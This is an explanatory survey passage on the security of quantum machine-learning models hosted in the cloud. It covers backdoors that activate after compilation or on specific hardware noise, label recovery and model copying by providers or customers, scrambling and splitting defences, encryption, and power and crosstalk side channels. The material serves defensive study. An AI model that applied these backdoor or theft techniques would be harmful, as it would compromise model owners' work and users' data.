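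The largest example in *How can we trust the output of quantum cloud computers?* (Abadi, 2026) is a circuit for solving a system of 16 linear equations, which took about 90 seconds. The team didn't generate or check any proofs, and they built the puzzles with a faster but less secure technique than the one in their security argument. The tests therefore show that a user can match a puzzle to a circuit's running time, but it is still unknown how long it takes to produce a proof.

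Each setup works for only one statement, so training the small circuit-board classifier, with its 238,000 circuit runs, would take at least 238,000 setups. The scheme is better suited to a single valuable result. It also assumes the user is honest, and the team leaves open how to protect a provider from a user's false accusations.

The Newcastle protocol is designed to prove a quantum computation, but its main drawback for a hosted model is that the circuit is public, so everyone who checks the computation can see the model. zkQML hides the model but proves nothing about quantum hardware. Neither team tries to combine the two approaches, though in principle an owner could, because the third party's final check is an ordinary calculation. The owner could give a zero-knowledge proof that a circuit matching the public commitment passed that check.

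### Models that misbehave when run faithfully

Proof of execution shows that a specific model produced an answer, but the model may still be flawed. It may be badly trained or contain a backdoor, which makes it return an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. A backdoored model behaves normally on all other inputs, so it passes ordinary accuracy tests.

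*QDoor* (2023) describes a backdoor that appears only after compilation. Compilers for noisy machines sometimes replace a circuit with a slightly different one that has fewer two-qubit gates. In one example, this cut the number of gates from 32 to 16 and made the results more accurate, because the approximation caused less error than the noise from the extra gates. The attacker trains a model that behaves normally before compilation, even when the trigger is present, but responds to the trigger once compiled. The attacker then uploads the uncompiled version to a public library.

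The study tested this on two IBM machines. In one task, an eight-qubit model distinguished dresses from shirts. Before compilation, it classified 82.5% of normal images correctly, and the trigger never worked. After compilation, accuracy on one machine was 84.2%, and the trigger worked 99.8% of the time. In tasks with four types of clothing or digits, the trigger worked in 63% to 81% of cases. The attacker has to predict roughly how the user will compile the circuit, and on the noisier machine only some compiler settings activated the backdoor.

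Inspecting or testing the original circuit doesn't reveal the problem. Comparing it with the compiled circuit may not reveal it either, because the difference stays within the tolerance the user gave the compiler. An owner's commitment should therefore refer to the compiled circuit, and auditors should test that version. The same advice applies to converting a circuit to arithmetic, as zkQML does, because the conversion also changes the circuit slightly.

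The compiler may also be malicious. *Backdoor Threats in Variational Quantum Circuits* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) reviews attacks in which the compiler inserts extra gates. An earlier attack of this type, QTrojan, sends every input to the same class, which any accuracy test would reveal. Subtler changes are harder to notice, but a user who compiles locally with trusted software avoids these attacks.

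*QDoor* suggests retraining a downloaded model on private data or running existing detection tools on the compiled circuit. Many of those tools rely on intermediate values, which a user can't read out of a quantum circuit. *QSentry* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses only the measured expectation values. It groups inputs with similar results and treats the smallest group as suspicious. Its reported F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 75.8% when 1% of the inputs were poisoned and 93.2% when 10% were. The method can find a backdoor only if some of the inputs contain the trigger. A customer who receives just a label can't use it, but the model's owner or an auditor could.

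Attacks have also improved. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (July 2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger changes with each input. According to its abstract, the backdoor survives visual inspection, fine-tuning (a light form of retraining) and a standard statistical detection method.

Jiang and Chen also describe a backdoor for optimisation problems that activates only on a machine with a particular noise pattern. A test on a simulator or a different processor would miss it, so auditors would have to test the compiled circuit on the machine that serves customers. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the owner recompiled the model. Some cloud services recompile it for every job unless the owner asks for exact-circuit execution.

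## Keeping the provider from copying data and models

An auditor can test a compiled circuit because it is a readable list of instructions, but the provider that runs the circuit receives the same list. The provider can copy it by saving a file, which leaves no trace in the results. Users who detect tampering can reject the result and run the job elsewhere, but they will probably never find out that their data have been copied, and couldn't get the data back if they did.

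### Reading a picture's features from four gates

In the four-qubit model that Kundu and Ghosh describe, each feature is the angle of an RZ gate on its own qubit. Suppose an autoencoder compresses a circuit-board picture to the numbers 1.62, 2.71, 0.85 and 0.21. The file that goes to the provider then contains these lines:

```
rz(1.62) q[0];
rz(2.71) q[1];
rz(0.85) q[2];
rz(0.21) q[3];
```

The features are the numbers in brackets. A compiler may merge an encoding gate with a trained RZ gate next to it, so that a feature of 1.62 and a trained angle of 0.40 become a single rotation by 2.02. This hides little, because the trained angles stay the same across a batch of pictures while the features change with each one. If the next picture's merged angle is 3.30, its first feature is 1.28 larger than the previous picture's.

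*QuMoS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that the provider can also get the trained angles of a hosted model by posing as a customer. The provider submits a known input, waits for the compiled circuit and cancels the encoding gates with their inverses. If the known feature is 0, the merged angle is the trained angle, 0.40.

To rebuild even a rough version of the picture from the four features, a thief would need the other half of the autoencoder, which the quantum provider doesn't receive. But training a competing classifier requires only the features and the labels.

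### Recovering the labels

The labels stay with whoever calculates the training error, but *Quantum Data Breach* (Upadhyay and Ghosh, 2024) shows how a quantum provider could work them out. The model gradually learns to predict the labels during training, and the provider sees the model's outputs. The provider saves each encoding circuit with its output, then recognises the same image on the next pass over the data.

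Suppose the model labels a picture as A in the first pass and as B in the next two. A majority vote gives B. Later passes should count more because the model makes fewer mistakes as training goes on. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, B wins by 5 to 1.

Upadhyay and Ghosh tested this attack on the Iris flower dataset and four image datasets of digits, clothing, Japanese characters and letters. Each image dataset had four classes and 700 training examples, compressed to eight features. On a noiseless simulator, majority voting recovered 86% of the labels on average, and weights that rose exponentially and then levelled off recovered 92%. Recovery was lower when the victim's model was poorly trained, because the thief depends on that model's quality. For Iris models trained to various accuracies on a noisy simulator, the thief recovered between 70% and 80% of the labels on average.

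The thief can then clean the stolen data. Upadhyay and Ghosh trained four kinds of conventional classifier on it and looked for examples where all four disagreed with the recovered label. They changed the label if the classifiers were confident enough and otherwise dropped the example. This removed about 30% of the wrong labels on average and discarded about 2% of the data.

Finally, they trained the same four-qubit model on the original Iris data and on the stolen version. The test accuracies were 88% and 86%, a difference of one or two flowers in a test set of 66. All these experiments ran on simulators.

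The attack assumes the thief knows how the user compressed the data, which encoding the user chose and which qubit each feature belongs to. Upadhyay and Ghosh call this a strong assumption. They also limit the attack to models that turn expectation values into labels with softmax, a fixed formula that the provider can apply too. The circuit-board classifier has a trained layer at this step, and if that layer runs on the user's laptop, the provider doesn't have its weights. A successful thief learns only which examples belong to the same class and still doesn't know what the classes mean.

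As a defence, the user can add a fake class, measure every qubit, and keep secret which group of qubits gives the right label. The user trains the model to give correct labels from that group and wrong labels from the full set of qubits. This reduced the share of labels the thief recovered from 90% or more to between 10% and 40%, depending on the dataset, and lowered the user's training accuracy by about 2%.

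This defence leaves the features readable, and it works only if the provider doesn't try other groups of qubits. A four-qubit model has just 11 groups of two or more qubits, and an eight-qubit model has 247. A provider could recover the labels with each group in turn and keep the set of labels that is easiest for conventional classifiers to learn. Upadhyay and Ghosh didn't test this attack.

### Copying a model through its answers

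A customer who never sees the circuit can copy a hosted model by sending it many inputs and training another model on the answers. Debus and colleagues consider direct copying the obvious route for hardware providers and software suppliers, so this attack is mainly useful to outsiders. Hiding the circuit from the provider doesn't prevent the attack, because customers still receive answers.

Fu, Yang and Chu (2024), in *QuantumLeak*, tested an attack that copies a model by training on its answers. The targets were four-qubit classifiers that they had trained themselves and ran on IBM's 27-qubit Auckland machine. They submitted 6,000 unlabelled pictures, three times each over a day, and received the model's probabilities for each class. They trained several copies on random parts of these answers and combined their predictions by vote. On the digits 0 and 1, the combined copies were 86.8% accurate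 and the original model 86.2%. On pullovers and dresses, the figures were 75.8% and 76.1%. The test used only 500 pictures, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. In one configuration, cutting the number of queries from 6,000 to 1,500 reduced the combined copies' accuracy from 86.8% to 73.9%.

A later attack by Fu, Zhao and Zhang (2025), *CopyQNN*, used 200 answers, compared with 18,000 in the earlier study. They sent 40 pictures to a model on IBM's 127-qubit Brisbane machine, five times each over a day. They had already trained part of the copy on unlabelled pictures from a different task, so they needed the answers only to train a small classifier on top. They also discarded the 40% of pictures whose answers varied least over the day, because stable answers were wrong more often in their tests.

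Across ten two-class tasks, where random guessing gives 50%, the copies averaged 79.0% accuracy. The *QuantumLeak* method averaged 70.3%, and a plain copy trained on all the answers averaged 74.1%. The results varied a lot between tasks. The new method reached 98.7% for the digits 0 and 1 but only 63.9% for pullovers and dresses, where *QuantumLeak* reached 84.5%. Fu and colleagues chose the 40% cut because it gave the best test results, which a real thief might not be able to measure.

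The main results in both studies come from copies with the same circuit layout as the original. A thief who has to guess the layout might do worse. But both teams queried real quantum computers, whereas the review *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) finds that researchers often test such attacks only in simulation.

An owner can limit the number of queries, but a limit low enough to stop someone from copying the model with 200 queries would also stop many honest customers. *QuantumLeak* suggests a watermark instead. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, such as pictures with a small square in one place. If a competitor's model gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of copying. The watermark doesn't prevent the theft, and neither study tested whether it survives copying.

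### Scrambling the data with secret qubits

The provider must be able to read the gates, so *PristiQ* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) scrambles the data inside the circuit. It uses amplitude encoding, which stores each feature as an amplitude, so four qubits hold 16 features.

The user adds one or more secret qubits, rotates each by a secret angle and shuffles the amplitudes with a secret sequence of CNOT gates. The angles and the sequence form the key. Suppose one data qubit holds the features 0.6 and 0.8, and the user rotates one secret qubit by 60°. The secret qubit then has the amplitudes cos 30° = 0.87 and sin 30° = 0.50, and the two qubits together have four:

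0.52, 0.30, 0.69, 0.40.

Each feature now appears twice, once multiplied by 0.87 and once by 0.50. A CNOT gate swaps the second and fourth numbers, which gives 0.52, 0.40, 0.69 and 0.30. A special compiler then merges the encoding gates with the scrambling gates, so the provider can't tell where one group ends and the other begins.

The user's original model fails on scrambled data, so an automatic search designs a new one and trains it on data scrambled with the same key. In noiseless simulations with two secret qubits, scrambling reduced the original model's accuracy in classifying two digits from 99.1% to 49.8%, while the new model scored 99.1%. For three types of clothing, the new model scored 79.1%, slightly above the original model's 77.4% on unscrambled data, probably because the search found a better circuit.

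Wang and colleagues also ran a small test on IBM's five-qubit Manila processor, using three data qubits, two secret qubits and 100 pictures of two digits. The original model was right 95% of the time on unscrambled data and 64% on scrambled data. The new model reached 95% on scrambled data.

In the simulations, scrambling also defeated a thief who used a model built for unscrambled pictures and didn't adapt it. That model's accuracy on stolen pictures of three digits fell from 92.3% to 36.3% with scrambling, close to the 33% expected from guessing. But a provider could copy the user's method and train a model directly on the scrambled data. The user's own results show that such training works, and the provider could recover the labels from the outputs.

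The provider might also be able to undo the scrambling. The user's model works with only one key, so every picture is scrambled the same way. In the example, a second picture with the features 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.69, 0.30, 0.52 and 0.40. In both pictures, the first number is 1.73 times the fourth, and the third is 1.73 times the second. The provider can therefore tell which numbers belong to the same feature and recover the features' relative sizes.

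The order of the features is then the only secret left. The team built its shuffles from CNOT gates, which can produce only about 20 billion shuffles on six qubits and about 10 million on Manila's five. An ordinary computer can try them all. Wang and colleagues tested neither of these attacks and give no proof of secrecy. A provider that learned the key could unscramble every picture it had saved. The provider can read the trained circuit in any case, because the method protects only the data.

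### Splitting the model among several providers

*QuMoS* protects the model instead of the data. The owner divides the model into small circuits and sends them to different providers. The first circuits process the picture, and their measured outputs become rotation angles in the next circuit. An automatic search decides how to connect the circuits, which gates each one contains and which provider runs it. The search looks for a design that works well as a whole but whose parts are of little use alone. Its security score is

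score = 1 − (accuracy of the best part held by one provider) / (accuracy of the whole model).

For four digits, the whole model was right 76.3% of the time and its most accurate part 28.7%, so the score was 0.62. The table gives the most accurate split design for each task.

| Task | Model at one provider | Split model | Best part of the split model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 95.3% | 94.7% | 53.0% | 50% |
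| Two types of clothing | 95.7% | 94.0% | 63.0% | 50% |
| Four digits | 75.7% | 76.3% | 28.7% | 25% |
| Four types of clothing | 81.7% | 80.7% | 35.3% | 25% |

The three "providers" were simulators that imitated the noise of three IBM machines, so the study doesn't show how well a split model would run across separate companies. Splitting alone also isn't enough to protect a model. When Wang and colleagues divided one by hand into identical circuits, a single provider's part was almost as accurate as the whole.

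The score can be misleading for accuracies below chance. When the search gave priority to security, the best part for two digits scored 40.7%, which counts as safer than 53.0%, but a thief could reverse every answer and be right 59.3% of the time. An adaptive provider could also keep its part of the model and train a small classifier on top, much as the *CopyQNN* attack does. Wang and colleagues measured only how well the parts worked without further training.

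If the providers collude, they can reassemble the whole model. The most secure design for classifying four types of clothing used only two providers, so either one would need only the other's help. A reseller could reassemble the model alone, because an owner who split it among the hardware makers on Braket, for example, would still send every part through AWS. The providers that run the first circuits also still receive the picture's features.

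### What a proof of secrecy adds

In the experiments with *PristiQ* and *QuMoS*, one kind of attack did badly on a few small tasks, but a more sophisticated attack might do better. A proof of secrecy, such as the one for the blind protocol used in Oxford, covers every possible attack, as long as the equipment behaves as the proof assumes.

A user can hide a qubit in a similar way with two random bits. The first determines whether the user swaps the amplitudes for 0 and 1, and the second whether the user reverses the sign of the amplitude for 1. For anyone without the two bits, any measurement of the qubit is equally likely to give either result, whatever its original state. No better algorithm or faster computer can change this. But the user needs new random bits for every qubit, whereas *PristiQ* reuses one key.

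*Reverse Delegated Training and Private Inference via Perfectly-Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (Ortega and Martin-Delgado, 2026) applies this level of secrecy to quantum neural networks. Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In one of the paper's two scenarios, several data owners supply encrypted data to train another user's network. In the other, a user sends encrypted data to a hosted network. The scheme protects the data perfectly, but it protects the server's model only probabilistically. Users would normally have to send encrypted qubits, which IBM and Braket don't accept.

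*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Training of Quantum Neural Networks by Using Mixed States* (2025) describes a weaker protection for clients who have a small quantum device. The client combines genetic data from a batch of patients into each quantum state it sends, so the server never receives any single patient's record. Batching also reduces the number of circuit runs. But a server that received many copies of the same state could still estimate the batch average.

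### Leaks that the provider may not intend

A customer's circuit can leak even if the provider keeps its promises, because an employee with access to the job files can copy them. Kundu and Ghosh also warn that someone inside the data centre could measure how much power the control equipment uses.

Each type of gate needs its own pulses, so changes in power use can reveal which gates ran and when. Xu and Erata (2023), in *Exploration of Quantum Computer Power Side-Channels*, were the first to show how an attacker could use this. They developed five attacks and tested them with real pulse data from cloud quantum computers, but they didn't measure power in a commercial data centre. *Quantum Circuit Reconstruction from Power Side-Channel Attacks on Quantum Computer Controllers* (2024) explains how to rebuild a secret circuit from recordings of the controllers' power use. An attacker needs physical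 access to the equipment to make these recordings.

Power use may reveal more about a model's design than about its data. The RZ gates in the decoy-pulse experiment changed the phase of later pulses, not their strength, so a reading of total power would probably show the layout of such a circuit but not the four features.

*An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) reports a demonstration of linked attacks on trapped-ion hardware. The attacker first learns about a model from unintended signals, then uses this knowledge to choose noise that will disrupt it. The attacks don't need error-corrected machines, but on a commercial service the attacker would still need a way to pick up the signals and inject the noise.

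Other customers could be a threat if they shared the user's processor. Kundu and Ghosh describe two kinds of leak. One comes from resets, which are supposed to return every qubit to 0 between runs but sometimes fail. If resets fail 2% of the time and a victim's qubit always ends at 1, an attacker who measures it after each of 500 runs will read 1 about ten times, compared with never if the qubit always ends at 0. The machine must alternate between the two customers' runs for this to work, because the attacker gets only one reading if the machine finishes the victim's job first.

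The other leak comes from crosstalk, in which gates on some qubits disturb their neighbours. An attacker who controls the neighbouring qubits could detect the disturbance, or run gates there to cause errors in the victim's results. Fu and colleagues cite a measurement on IBM's Melbourne processor in which crosstalk raised phase-flip errors by 20% in a circuit with only nine CNOT gates.

An attack through crosstalk requires two customers on one processor at the same time. Commercial services currently run customers' jobs one at a time, so a stranger has little opportunity to exploit either kind of leak. That opportunity could grow if operators divided large processors among several customers to shorten queues. A customer could then reserve a whole machine, as Braket already allows.
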